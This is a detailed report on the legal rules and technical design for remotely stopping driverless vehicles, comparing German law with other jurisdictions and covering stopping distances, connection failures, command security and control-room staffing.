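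According to *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, by the law firm CMS, the German ordinance on remote driving treats a person who steers from outside the vehicle as a driver within the meaning of section 18. That person must constantly observe the traffic and follow the traffic rules. If one employee both supervises automated vehicles and takes over the steering remotely, the standard of liability changes at the moment of the takeover, which the control room's software should log.

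The data the keeper must store will often decide a dispute. They include when someone activated or deactivated the driving system, which commands the vehicle received from outside, and how good the connection was. The keeper must store them whenever the technical supervisor intervenes, and after accidents and near misses. Under section 1g(7), a person with an accident claim can demand the data needed to pursue it.

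These records make it much easier to prove that a supervisor responded late to a signal than that the supervisor missed a danger the vehicle did not signal. If the vehicle signalled at 14:03 that it needed deactivating and the supervisor acted at 14:06, the delay is on record. If the vehicle sent no signal, a claimant has to show that the supervisor knew or should have known of the danger from some other source. Supervisors therefore have a stronger legal reason to respond to signals than to look for what the vehicle has missed. A supervisor whose negligence causes a death could also face prosecution under German criminal law, which punishes individuals, not companies.

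### Should a company be allowed to hold the role?

Only a natural person can currently be the technical supervision. In its February 2026 position paper, *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten*, the German digital industry association Bitkom asks the legislator to let a legal person hold the role, with specific operational tasks assigned within the organisation, so that fleets can grow. Bitkom also wants simpler procedures for extending existing operating areas.

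A fleet that runs day and night needs several supervisors to cover its shifts, and people fall ill, take leave and resign. If the law ties a vehicle to one named engineer, each gap in the roster becomes a legal problem, even if the control room is fully staffed. A company can decide how many people to employ, which software to buy and how quickly alerts must be answered. An individual supervisor has little influence over these decisions but may have to answer for their consequences.

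The rule on helpers solves part of the problem, since an operator can have one qualified supervisor and several less formally qualified people at the screens. But Section 14(3), for example, expressly assigns the examination after a stop to the appointed technical supervisor, who could become a bottleneck in a large fleet.

The main reason to keep a named person is that the checks in section 14(1) work only on people. An authority can examine an engineer's training and driving record, but a company has no driving record to examine. The authority can also revoke an area approval if nobody on the roster meets the requirements. A named person also has a reason to resist a manager who wants to keep vehicles running in doubtful conditions, because that person would face the consequences. But an employee who fears dismissal may still give way, and nothing in sections 1d to 1f expressly protects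 a supervisor who orders a stop that turns out to be unnecessary.

A workable compromise would let the company hold the role but require it to name, for each vehicle at every minute of operation, a qualified person authorized to stop it. The company would be responsible for staffing and equipment, and that person for decisions at the screen. Bitkom's proposal could lead to this division if it required named, qualified people in the operational roles. Otherwise, the authority would know which company was responsible but not who could stop the vehicle.

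### How other legal systems assign the power

The EU's type-approval rules for driverless vehicles, Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, provide for a remote intervention operator only where the driving system's safety concept requires one. This person may perform the on-board operator's tasks from outside the vehicle if it is safe to do so. Those tasks include deactivating the driving system and requesting a minimal risk manoeuvre, so the power to stop the vehicle comes from the list of on-board operator tasks, not from the definition of remote intervention.

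The regulation governs the vehicle's design and leaves questions such as who employs the operator and what training that person needs to national law. This matters in Germany because of the change to section 1e. A vehicle with an EU approval may have been designed around a remote intervention operator, but its keeper in Germany must still ensure that someone performs the technical supervisor's tasks. The manufacturer's manual should show how the two roles correspond. For now, EU type-approval for Level 4 vehicles covers only small series of up to 1,500, according to the Bundestag's research service.

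In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a licensing scheme for journeys without a user in charge, meaning journeys with nobody in the vehicle who could be asked to take over. A licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The licence concerns the organisation, including its repute, finances and competence. The Act does not define an individual who may order a stop and leaves the details to regulations. The government has planned full implementation for the second half of 2027. The British duty is wider than the German one because it includes detecting problems, while the German duty to deactivate begins when the vehicle sends a signal.

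Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless operation under a permit since April 2023. The permit holder must appoint a supervisor, who either travels in the vehicle or sits at remote monitoring equipment. A remote supervisor must watch whether this equipment is working and, if it is not, immediately take steps to end the operation. German law instead relies on the vehicle to respond when the connection is lost. The Japanese rule is useful if a screen freezes while the radio link still works, since the vehicle may then not stop on its own.

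Switzerland's ordinance on automated driving, in force since March 2025, requires control-centre operators to monitor driverless vehicles on approved routes. The vehicle's recorder must store the start and end of each emergency manoeuvre and any safety-relevant fault, which helps investigators judge the human response.

French law allows only authorised persons to intervene remotely in automated passenger transport systems. They can deactivate the driving system, instruct it to perform, change or interrupt a manoeuvre, or confirm one that it has proposed. Interrupting a manoeuvre is a more limited step than deactivation, since it can prevent a risky turn without necessarily ending the trip.

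California's 2018 testing regulations defined a remote operator as a licensed person outside the driver's seat who engages and monitors the vehicle and can talk to its occupants. Under the definition, the remote operator "may also" be able to drive the vehicle or bring it to a minimal risk condition, so the ability to stop it was optional. In 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed separate definitions for remote drivers and remote assistants, which would make it easier to set different requirements for each.

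An international regulation would not remove these differences by itself. In January 2026, the United Nations working party on automated vehicles approved a draft global regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. Such a regulation can harmonise what a driving system must be able to do, including how it responds to a request to stop. Individual countries would still largely decide how the person who makes the request is appointed and what that person is liable for.

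The table summarises the roles whose holder, power and duty can be compared directly. The California row describes the regulations of 2018.

| | Holder | Power to stop | Duty | Qualification | Liability | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Natural person; the keeper, if qualified, or an appointee | Deactivate at any time | Deactivate without delay when the vehicle signals the need | Engineering or technician's qualification, manufacturer's training, driving licence, reliability | Supervisor for fault; keeper without fault | Not fixed for regular operation |
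| EU type-approval | Remote intervention operator, if the safety concept includes one | Deactivate; request a minimal risk manoeuvre | Left to national law | Left to national law | Left to national law | Outside the vehicle |
| Great Britain | Licensed operator, usually a company | Not assigned to an individual | Detect and respond to problems during the journey | Good repute, sound finances and competence of the operator | Penalties and action against the licence | Not fixed in the Act |
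| Japan | Supervisor appointed by the permit holder | End the driverless operation | Watch the monitoring equipment; end the operation if it fails | Training by the permit holder | Action against the permit; general accident law | At the monitoring equipment or on board |
| France | Authorised person | Deactivate; interrupt a manoeuvre | Follows from the safety rules of the transport system | Authorisation for the task | General accident law | Outside the vehicle |
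| California | Remote operator | Optional | Engage and monitor the vehicle | Driving licence for the vehicle's class | Manufacturer must show financial cover | Anywhere except the driver's seat |

### Choices for a lawmaker or operator

A lawmaker first has to decide whether a person or a company should hold the power to order a stop. Licensing a company suits large fleets, because the company controls the budget, roster and equipment and can pay substantial penalties, but it may be hard to tell who within the company was responsible. Naming a person makes it easier to check qualifications and trace decisions, but an employee may be blamed for understaffing that management caused. For a small operator with one route, a named supervisor is simple and sufficient. A large fleet needs both a responsible company and a named person on duty, and operators can arrange this through contracts and rosters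 even where the law requires only one of them.

A supervisor's duty that begins with a signal from the vehicle is easy to state, train for and check against the log. It also avoids blaming supervisors for events they were not shown. However, it does not cover cases where the vehicle misreads a hose or flood and sends no signal. A duty to detect every danger would cover them, but it would require almost constant observation and remove much of the economic advantage of driverless operation. It could also encourage supervisors to protect themselves by stopping vehicles at the slightest doubt.

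A practical middle course would give the supervisor an unconditional power to stop the vehicle, a duty to use it when the vehicle signals the need, and a duty to act on any credible warning that reaches the control room. The company would have to ensure that warnings get there, with a staffed telephone line for the police and an alert when several vehicles stop in the same place. Protecting supervisors from discipline for an honest but unnecessary stop would make them more willing to use the power. That protection should not cover repeated careless stops, because a vehicle halted in a live lane can also cause an accident.

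The lawmaker must also decide what the supervisor needs to know. An engineering degree helps with faults and sensor messages, but engineers are expensive and the degree does not show that someone can judge traffic. A driving licence shows basic knowledge of the rules and is a sensible minimum for anyone who approves manoeuvres. Someone who only orders stops has to recognise a dangerous scene on a screen and find the right command quickly, so training on the specific vehicle, with a practical test, is more relevant than a degree or a licence. The German rules come close to matching qualifications to tasks in this way for helpers, but keep the engineering requirement for the person who remains responsible. An operator elsewhere could copy this division by having an engineer on call to interpret faults and trained supervisors at the screens, as long as the supervisors may order a stop without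 asking the engineer first.

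## Carrying out a remote stop, from command to standstill

In a remote stop, a person decides to stop the vehicle, a message is sent over a mobile network, and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself. Wolf and colleagues include this sequence in a state diagram, which shows the conditions a vehicle can be in and the actions that take it from one to the next. They say tests in real operation still have to confirm it.

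### The states of the vehicle

The diagram covers a whole working day, from unplugging the vehicle to parking it. Four of its states matter for a stop.

| State | Vehicle | Driving system | What the remote supervisor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored automated driving | Moving | On | Nothing before connecting to the vehicle |
| Monitored automated driving | Moving | On | Trigger a minimal risk manoeuvre; end the monitoring |
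| Activated minimal risk condition | Standing | On, waiting for release | Release the vehicle; enter an alternative manoeuvre; deactivate the driving system |
| Deactivated minimal risk condition | Standing | Off | Reactivate the driving system; end the service |

Vehicles normally drive unmonitored, so a supervisor must connect to one before stopping it. The supervisor can then trigger the minimal risk manoeuvre. The driving system can also trigger the manoeuvre, and if it does so while nobody is watching, it automatically sends a request to the control room. In every case the vehicle comes to a standstill with its driving system still on.

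Wolf and colleagues also adapted the diagram to German law, which did not then allow remote driving in regular operation. The vehicle comes to a standstill the same way in both versions, but the German one has fewer options for getting it moving again. In the general version, a supervisor may steer the vehicle remotely past an obstacle if it cannot continue by itself. In the German version, the supervisor may only approve or propose a manoeuvre, which the vehicle then drives itself. If that fails, the vehicle stays where it is until someone comes to move it, so a poor stopping place is harder to correct in Germany. The country has since issued an ordinance on remote driving, but Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) note in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that it does not explicitly address Level 4 vehicles.

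The diagram and the German Road Traffic Act also use "deactivation" differently. In the diagram, the supervisor deactivates the driving system after the vehicle has stopped. Under the Act, deactivation can happen during the journey and triggers the stop, so the legal command combines two steps of the diagram, the minimal risk manoeuvre and the switching off. Control-room software built from the diagram alone might offer the deactivation button only for stationary vehicles, which would not satisfy the Act.

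### From the supervisor's screen to the brakes

Suppose a taxi has stopped at a fire hose and a second is heading for the same street. The fleet manager asks a remote supervisor to connect to the second taxi. The supervisor looks at the taxi's camera images, checks that the screen shows the right vehicle and selects the stop command.

*Automated road transport systems* (2024), a non-binding paper on method from the French Ministry for Transportation, warns that a supervisor who turns or zooms a camera that the driving system also uses may change what the system perceives. The paper suggests allowing this only while no manoeuvre is under way, or giving the supervisor separate cameras. Separate cameras are better for stopping, because the supervisor needs a close look while the vehicle is still moving.

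The vehicle then has to verify that the command came from its control room and that nobody altered it on the way. The German ordinance on automated vehicles from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr requires manufacturers to ensure the integrity, authenticity and availability of data transmission. The control room also needs to check whether the person at the desk may give the order. It should do this at the start of the shift, because asking for a password at the moment of the stop would add several seconds.

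The stop command is a tiny message sent over the mobile network, whereas the supervisor's video needs a fast and stable link. BASt's *Research Needs in Teleoperation* (2025), a report by a working group under Germany's federal road research institute, makes a similar distinction between advice, which may need little data, and continuous remote driving with high-resolution video. A connection can therefore be too weak for video but still strong enough to carry a stop command. The software should keep the command available in this condition, because losing the picture may be a reason to stop the vehicle.

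The vehicle must then check that the command is genuine, whatever its type, but it may examine the merits of only some types of command. The French Ministry for Transportation distinguishes an instruction to interrupt a manoeuvre from a pure command, because the driving system protects people while carrying out the instruction and remains responsible for the result. Under such an instruction, a vehicle halfway across a junction could presumably clear it before stopping. German law, as described above, allows the vehicle to examine the merits of a specified manoeuvre but not of a deactivation.

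The control room needs confirmation of the stop, preferably in two messages, one when the vehicle accepts the command and one when its wheels have stopped. A display that shows "stopped" after the first message misleads the supervisor, since the vehicle may still be looking for a place to stop. If no confirmation arrives, the supervisor cannot tell whether the command or the reply was lost. The vehicle's automatic stop after a link failure reduces the risk that it keeps driving, but only if it detects the failure. The supervisor should repeat the command. If there is still no confirmation after a fixed number of seconds, the supervisor should alert a field worker, and also the police if the vehicle may be endangering people.

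The vehicle also keeps a record of the stop. Under Annex 2 of the German ordinance, the stored data on outside commands include their source, destination and transmission time. The prescribed format gives the time of deactivation only to the second, and a vehicle at 50 km/h covers 14 m in a second. Operators that want to reconstruct a collision should log the steps of a stop with more precise timestamps.

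### Four ways to stop

**Braking in the lane** is the quickest way to stop. It suits a danger directly ahead that the driving system has misread, such as the hose or floodwater, because the vehicle can do it without understanding the street. The main risk is a rear-end collision, whether the vehicle brakes on a remote order or because it has lost its connection. In an earlier study, several members of Brettin's team simulated a remotely driven vehicle that lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle following. They varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time and concluded that, on their assumptions, this fallback can be unsafe. A rear-end collision was likely even when the vehicle braked no harder than a human driver would.

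Hard braking can also throw passengers off their feet, so an emergency stop in a shuttle with standing passengers may injure more people than it protects. One test criterion in the German ordinance uses an assumed deceleration of 2.4 m/s² for vehicles that carry standing or unbelted passengers and 6 m/s² for others.

Wolf and colleagues leave the emergency stop out of their diagram because they assume that every minimal risk manoeuvre ends safely. They concede that without this assumption the supervisor would need a command to override the driving system and stop the vehicle immediately. The assumption is weakest when a supervisor intervenes because the system has misread the scene, since the same faulty perception would guide the search for a stopping place. A control room therefore needs commands for both the minimal risk manoeuvre and the emergency stop. Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues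 (2022), in *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles*, had already named both as examples of actions that a person who only monitors a vehicle might trigger.

**Pulling to the edge** keeps the lane clear and suits busy roads with free space at the kerb, provided the driving system works. It takes longer and is harder than stopping in the lane, because the vehicle has to find a gap, watch for cyclists and perhaps change lanes. It fails when parked cars fill the kerb or the hazard lies between the vehicle and the edge. It is dangerous when the system has overlooked a person, as in the 2023 Cruise crash, when a robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

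**Driving on to a safer place** makes sense in a tunnel, on a level crossing or in front of a fire station, where stopping immediately would create a new danger. In a related example from the French Ministry for Transportation, the supervisor orders the vehicle to turn off at a junction to avoid a hazard, as long as the new route stays within the vehicle's design domain.

This stop depends on a vehicle that can still drive reliably. If a defect forces a German vehicle into the minimal risk state, the vehicle must brake from its normal speed and then use an emergency driving function that allows only walking pace with hazard lights on. At 5 km/h, a lay-by 500 m away takes six minutes to reach. On a fast road the slow vehicle is an obstacle, and the defect may get worse or smoke may fill the cabin before it gets there. The supervisor must therefore be able to change the order to an immediate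 stop on the way.

**Switching the automated function off** is best for a vehicle that has already stopped, for example after an accident or when someone has to work next to it. According to Wolf and colleagues, the driving system then stops calculating a path, so the vehicle cannot set off on its own. If the supervisor switches the function off too early, the vehicle cannot clear the lane until someone reactivates the system or drives the vehicle away.

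A German vehicle deactivated while moving must still stop safely, so parts of its driving system have to keep working until it does. If the software simply cut the driving function at speed, nobody would be steering, and only a separate emergency function, if the vehicle had one, could bring it to a halt. Operators should ask the manufacturer exactly which functions continue after the command and have the answer tested on a closed track.

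### How far the vehicle travels

The following calculation is illustrative. A taxi is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and the supervisor is already watching when an obstacle appears. The supervisor takes two seconds to recognise it and give the command, and the link delays the picture and the command by 0.3 seconds in total. The stopping distance is the speed multiplied by these 2.3 seconds, plus the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

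d = v × (t_reaction + t_link) + v² / (2a)

| Speed | Before braking begins | Braking at 4 m/s² | Braking at 2 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 6 m | 1 m | 2 m | 7 to 8 m |
| 30 km/h | 19 m | 9 m | 17 m | 28 to 37 m |
| 50 km/h | 32 m | 24 m | 48 m | 56 to 80 m |

The vehicle itself can react much faster. The test criterion in the German ordinance allows 0.1 seconds to start braking, during which a taxi at 50 km/h covers 1.4 m. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it stops after a total of about 26 m, ignoring the short time the brakes take to build up force. It would therefore stop well short of an obstacle 40 m ahead. If the taxi relied on the supervisor, it would start braking only 8 m before the obstacle and hit it at about 41 km/h.

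A faster network would change little. Removing the whole link delay saves only 4 m, while the taxi travels 28 m in the two seconds the supervisor takes. Two seconds is optimistic because it assumes the supervisor is watching this vehicle and has no other work. If the supervisor first needs ten seconds to connect and understand the scene, the taxi travels almost 140 m more.

A remote stop therefore cannot replace the vehicle's own collision avoidance. The German ordinance requires the vehicle itself to avoid collisions wherever it can do so by emergency braking, or by swerving without endangering others. An order from the control room helps when someone knows about a danger well before the vehicle reaches it. If the first taxi reports the hose while the second is still 300 m away, the supervisor has more than 20 seconds, which is enough to stop or divert the second taxi. Slowing a vehicle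 early, when a scene looks doubtful, makes a later order to stop much more useful, because at 10 km/h a watching supervisor can halt the vehicle within about two car lengths.

### When the connection fails

According to BASt, a lost connection has little or no effect on automated driving itself, since the driving system does not need remote help to steer. But without the connection, nobody can stop the vehicle from outside. German law therefore requires the vehicle to enter the minimal risk state when the link to its supervisor breaks. The French Ministry for Transportation likewise treats a link failure that prevents the remote operator from doing the job as a serious failure that requires a safety action.

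These rules do not specify how long the connection must be lost before it counts as a failure. If the vehicle stops after every brief interruption, it will often stand in live lanes for no reason. If it waits ten seconds at 50 km/h, it drives almost 140 m while nobody outside can stop it. With a rigid threshold, a vehicle could also keep switching between permitted and forbidden operation when the delay is close to the limit, which Brettin and colleagues illustrate with a hypothetical limit of 250 milliseconds. It is more sensible for the vehicle to slow down as the connection weakens and stop if the connection does not recover. Brettin and colleagues cite research by Neumeier and Facchi on adapting speed to network quality and planning routes only where coverage is good enough.

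Once the connection is lost, only on-board equipment can stop the vehicle. Brettin and colleagues quote BSI Flex 1886, the British standards body's guidance on remote operation, which requires vehicles to have enough self-driving ability to perform a safe minimal risk manoeuvre when the link degrades or fails, even if they are not meant to drive themselves continuously. The guidance calls stopping in a straight line "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios" and describes the problem as an area of research.

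Researchers on remote driving have looked for simpler solutions. In the "free corridor" method, described by Majstorović and colleagues, a safe path for stopping stays available in case the connection fails. In other methods, the remote driver sends short sections of path that each end in a standstill, so the vehicle stops unless a new section arrives, and no stop command has to get through. However, a path that was clear when it was sent may no longer be clear a second later, so the vehicle still needs sensors and software that can react to a pedestrian who steps into the path.

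Authorities can test the fallback. According to the French paper's summary, the EU's type-approval rules call for test scenarios in which remote equipment fails or the operator is absent, and the approval authority must also assess the loss of connectivity. The German ordinance allows testers to introduce artificial faults. An authority could use this to cut the connection at a difficult point in a test drive, such as just before a junction, and see where the vehicle stops.

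### Remote operation only where the vehicle can stop itself

The vehicle's own driving system, which is the fallback if the remote connection fails, is least reliable in the situations where vehicles most often need help. Brettin and colleagues describe a vehicle that reaches a construction site outside its design domain and calls a remote operator, who starts guiding it through. If the connection breaks halfway, the vehicle has to rely on a driving system that was not designed for those surroundings. It might hit a worker or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it. They note that some would call it a paradox that the only backup is the system that had to ask for help.

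A preprint of May 2026 proposes a separate design domain for remote operation. Under this proposal, a person may drive or assist a vehicle remotely only where the vehicle could still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without any connection. This domain may be larger than the driving system's, but it ends where the vehicle can no longer stop safely. At its edge, the operator hands control back to the driving system if conditions allow, or the vehicle stops while it still can. Operation beyond the edge would carry an unreasonable risk, although the preprint leaves open exceptions for emergencies, natural disasters and war zones.

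One proposal is for a dedicated on-board system to carry out the stopping manoeuvre. This departs from the ISO standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, which places the function within the driving system.

The strongest argument for the proposal is that nobody can guarantee a mobile connection. The connection depends on masts and on how many other people are using the network, neither of which the vehicle's manufacturer controls. A second network reduces the risk of losing the connection but doesn't remove it. Engineers can, however, build and test a vehicle's ability to stop without a connection. This ability also helps when a supervisor orders a stop, because a vehicle that can find a safe stopping place on its own can do so on command.

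The main difficulty is that the stopping system must work where the driving system does not. If the driving system cannot handle a construction site, the stopping system must still interpret the site well enough to choose a place to stop. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the narrower task to make development easier, but their paper illustrates the idea with an example and does not test it on a road. The restriction would also leave some vehicles waiting for a field worker where remote help would probably have succeeded. That is acceptable for vehicles with passengers in ordinary traffic, because the alternative is to rely on the connection holding at the most difficult point of the journey.

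German law partly addresses this problem. A vehicle that cannot continue because of the traffic situation may receive remote help only once it is in the minimal risk state, and it must return to that state if the connection fails during the manoeuvre. This leaves open Brettin and colleagues' question of whether the vehicle can return to that state in surroundings it could not handle alone. The Federal Motor Transport Authority should ask manufacturers to demonstrate that it can before granting an operating permit.

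### Proving that someone can always stop the vehicle

Under section 8(1) no. 2 of the ordinance, a German keeper must prove that the vehicle can be deactivated and manoeuvres approved throughout the operating area and at all times. For staff and premises, the next item on the list requires only a declaration at the application stage. Under section 9(7), the keeper must report later changes without delay, which would include a network company shutting down a mast on the route. The keeper loses the approval under section 10(1) no. 3 if deactivation is not assured.

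The ordinance does not say how to prove that this requirement is met. Taken literally, "at all times" is more than any keeper can guarantee about a mobile network. A workable reading is that the area must have good coverage and the vehicle must reliably stop by itself in any remaining gap.

To assess network coverage, a keeper can borrow from remote driving. Brettin and colleagues describe a procedure by Hans and colleagues for adding a region to the area of a remotely driven vehicle. It begins with local features such as speed limits, then uses a model to predict how often the connection will fail, because proving the rate by measurement alone would take more data than is practical to collect. The company then checks the performance of the connection, the system and the operator, and keeps monitoring once service begins. If conditions change, the vehicle goes into a minimal risk state until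 the company has reassessed them. Germany's ordinance on remote driving also includes network coverage in its description of the operating area.

An application would be convincing if it included connection measurements from every approved road, taken at busy and quiet times with the same antennas and network contracts as the vehicles use. The keeper should also send real stop commands where the connection is weakest and record how many arrive and how long they take. Each gap in coverage needs to be handled individually. For example, a vehicle that loses its connection in a tunnel will stop there, so the keeper should leave the tunnel out of the operating area, have coverage installed or show that the vehicle checks the link before entering.

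These rules do not suit a longer network outage well. The authority can suspend an approval only on grounds of road infrastructure, which hardly includes a mobile mast, and revocation seems excessive for a fault that can be repaired within a week. The authority could instead use its power to attach conditions and limit operation to streets that still have coverage.

### Protecting the stop command

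The stop command is a target for attack because anyone who can impersonate the control room could stop a vehicle without reason, and anyone who can block the control room's messages could interfere with a necessary stop.

The ordinance of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr requires the manufacturer to analyse threats to the data connection and take effective measures against them. It adopts most of UN Regulation No. 155, the international rules on vehicle cybersecurity, and requires encrypted connections based on open, established standards such as the TLS 1.3 protocol. It also recommends routing outside data into the vehicle through a central secure control unit. The Federal Motor Transport Authority examines the manufacturer's security concept together with the Federal Office for Information Security and checks on an actual vehicle whether the manufacturer has implemented the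 measures.

A vehicle must enter the minimal risk state after unauthorised access to its link. This rule keeps an intruder from driving the vehicle around, but it does not prevent needless stops, because the vehicle also halts when it detects interference. Protection against such stops requires a robust connection and people who can quickly verify the cause and release the vehicle.

Strict security can also block a genuine stop command, for example when the vehicle rejects it because a digital certificate has expired. Operators should therefore monitor certificates centrally and send a test command to each vehicle before it enters service. They should also separate the right to stop a vehicle from the right to move it. The ordinance lists a scheme of digital roles and rights as an example of what the manufacturer's functional description may contain. Such a scheme could let everyone on duty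 order a stop but only a few people release a vehicle or approve a manoeuvre. The French ministry's paper links additional remote interventions in the vehicle's connections to cybersecurity risks, which is a further reason for restraint.

The ordinance's detailed security rules cover the manufacturer and the vehicle. For the control room, section 13(6) only requires the keeper to provide computer systems suitable for the supervisor's duties. Other laws on network security may apply, but an operating authority would do well to ask the keeper for a security assessment of the control room too, because commands sent from there reach the vehicle with valid credentials.

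## Staffing the control room and deciding when to stop

A stop command is useful only if someone in the control room notices the danger, understands it and is free to act. That depends largely on how many vehicles each person looks after and how many need help at once.

### What a supervisor must understand first

Dix, Helmert and colleagues (2021), in *Autonom und unfallfrei*, examined the German supervisor's job from the perspective of work psychology while the law was still a draft. They used Endsley's model, which divides situation awareness into perceiving, understanding and projecting. At the fire scene, perceiving means seeing the long object on the screen and the taxi moving towards it. Understanding means recognising that the object is a hose in use and that firefighters are nearby. Projecting means foreseeing that the taxi will drive over the hose in a few seconds, and that stopping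 it in the wrong spot would block the next fire engine.

Dix and colleagues cite a study in which people taking over an automated car from inside perceived their surroundings within five to eight seconds but needed more than 20 seconds to understand what other road users were doing. For people operating a vehicle from outside, another study measured times from 29 to more than 162 seconds, depending on the problem. At 30 km/h, a vehicle travels 1.35 km in 162 seconds. Even 20 or 29 seconds is far longer than the two seconds assumed in the stopping-distance calculation.

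A driver usually gets earlier warning than a remote supervisor. Dix and colleagues describe a model in which drivers first notice something odd several hundred metres ahead, then look at it repeatedly, perhaps slow down, and only then choose a response. A supervisor who connects at the last stage has missed the earlier stages and sees only sections of the scene on separate screens.

Judgements of speed and distance are also unreliable. In one experiment, drivers' estimates of an oncoming vehicle's speed ranged from 50 per cent too low to 13 per cent too high. In another, distance estimates differed by up to 29 per cent depending on whether the observer sat in a car or on a chair beside it. A remote supervisor, like the observer on the chair, is outside the vehicle. The control-room display should therefore show measured speeds and distances as numbers.

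### Why one person cannot watch a fleet and handle one vehicle

In a study of search-and-rescue robots cited by Dix and colleagues, the robots' operators spent 30 per cent of their time solely on finding out and keeping track of what was going on around the robot. A supervisor working out how one taxi can get past the hose may not notice a second taxi heading for floodwater. Dix and colleagues conclude that operators need rules on who watches the remaining vehicles when one needs help. The simplest rule is that a supervisor who connects to a vehicle hands all the others to a named colleague.

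Too little work causes a different problem. According to one theory, people's capacity shrinks when demands are low, so someone who has been idle copes worse with a sudden task than someone who has been active. The job will probably combine quiet periods with peaks in which several vehicles need help at once. Night shifts add fatigue, errors and slower reactions.

An employer can keep supervisors alert during quiet periods by giving them other work, such as checking vehicle data, but they must be able to drop it instantly. Writing incident reports is more suitable than talking to distressed passengers, because a supervisor cannot simply hang up on a passenger when an alarm sounds.

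### What experiments have tested

Recent experiments have focused on the supervisor's display. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), nine experts with at least a year's experience of remote operation mapped the steps from a vehicle's request for help to its return to automated driving. They then rated 57 kinds of information as irrelevant, nice to have or necessary at each step.

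The team turned the results into a clickable display and tested it online with 36 people with an average age of 26. Each participant watched a vehicle drive through a series of photographs of an American neighbourhood until it requested help, then guided it by clicking points on the road. Clicking anywhere else produced an error message. Everyone first used a display that showed all the information throughout, then repeated the scene with one that showed less while the vehicle drove itself, and rated the usability of both.

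This display order is a weakness because participants already knew the scene when they reached the second display. The vehicle also reported its own problem, so the experiment provides little evidence about dangers that a vehicle fails to detect. Participants never had to stop a moving vehicle.

Two earlier studies, which the same paper reviews, used participants closer to the real job. Kettwich and colleagues had 13 control-centre professionals try a desk with six monitors and a touchscreen, using recorded videos. Schrank and colleagues tested the concept in simulated scenarios where a vehicle needed assistance, with 34 people whose degrees or technical qualifications met the German criteria. Both studies found good usability and acceptance. A desk that people like using may still be too slow in an emergency, so an operator should time its own staff on its own equipment before relying on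 them to stop a vehicle.

According to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the vehicle incorrect information. Waymo says its driving system can reject such suggestions, but it did not reject this one. The senator's office asks whether the assistant was looking at an outdated picture or did not hold an American driving licence. Either is possible, and each would need a different remedy.

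### How alerts reach the desk

Five of the nine experts mapped remote driving and the other four remote assistance. In the remote driving sequence, the vehicle recognises a problem, notifies the remote operator and begins a minimal risk manoeuvre at the same time. The display in the online study changed from green to blue when the vehicle needed human input. A colour change is enough for someone looking at that screen, but someone working on another vehicle also needs a sound.

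Control rooms also need alerts that do not come from any single vehicle. These can come from clusters of stopped vehicles or from telephone calls by passengers or the police. The software should also detect a sudden rise in one type of request, which may indicate a power failure.

Alarms are less useful when most of them are false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one scene in 10,000 is dangerous, and that software flags 95 per cent of dangerous scenes and 1 per cent of harmless ones. In 10,000 scenes it would flag about one dangerous scene and 100 harmless ones. Supervisors who know that roughly 99 alarms in 100 are false will respond more slowly, and stopping the vehicle every time would block many streets unnecessarily. The software should therefore rank alerts by urgency and separate requests for a stop from questions about a route.

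### When to stop without discussion

Some events leave no time to consult anyone, so an operator should decide in advance how to respond to them. For others, the response depends on where the vehicle is. A control room could start from the following list.

| Event | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle signals that its driving system needs deactivating | Deactivate at once | German law requires it |
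| Someone may be under the vehicle or caught on it | Stop immediately and prevent any further movement | Pulling over could drag the person |
| The vehicle is heading for people, water or fire without slowing | Emergency stop in the lane | The system may have misread the scene, so its search for a better place is unreliable |
| The vehicle moves in a way that nobody can explain | Stop, then alert a field worker and, if necessary, the police | The cause may be a software fault or an intruder |
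| A traffic light is dark | Judge: let the vehicle cross if it can take its turn, hold others back if a queue forms | A stopped vehicle may block the junction |
| A crowd is gathering ahead | Judge: divert, or stop a few streets earlier | Stopping in the crowd may trap the passengers |
| A passenger feels ill | Judge: speak to the passenger and choose a place that an ambulance can reach | The nearest kerb may be hard to reach |
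| The picture becomes poor | Judge: slow the vehicle, then stop it if the picture does not recover | Many interruptions last only moments |

The cases marked "judge" involve weighing two errors. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm if the vehicle drives on into it, and C the cost of a needless stop. Driving on has an expected cost of p × H, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Stopping is therefore better when

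p > C / (C + H)

If driving on into danger would be 50 times as bad as a needless stop, the supervisor should stop the vehicle when the probability of danger reaches about 2 per cent. If it would be only four times as bad, the threshold is 20 per cent. Nobody can do this calculation in two seconds, and the estimates of how bad each outcome would be are rough guesses. But a company can still use it when writing its instructions, for example to set a low threshold on a quiet residential street and a higher one on a level crossing, where a needless stop is itself dangerous.

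A needless stop also causes more disruption when other vehicles are stopping too. One taxi that hesitates at a junction for a minute is a nuisance, but five at the same junction can close it.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services in the state, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

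Waymo designed its vehicles to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a vehicle sometimes sends remote staff a confirmation request and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

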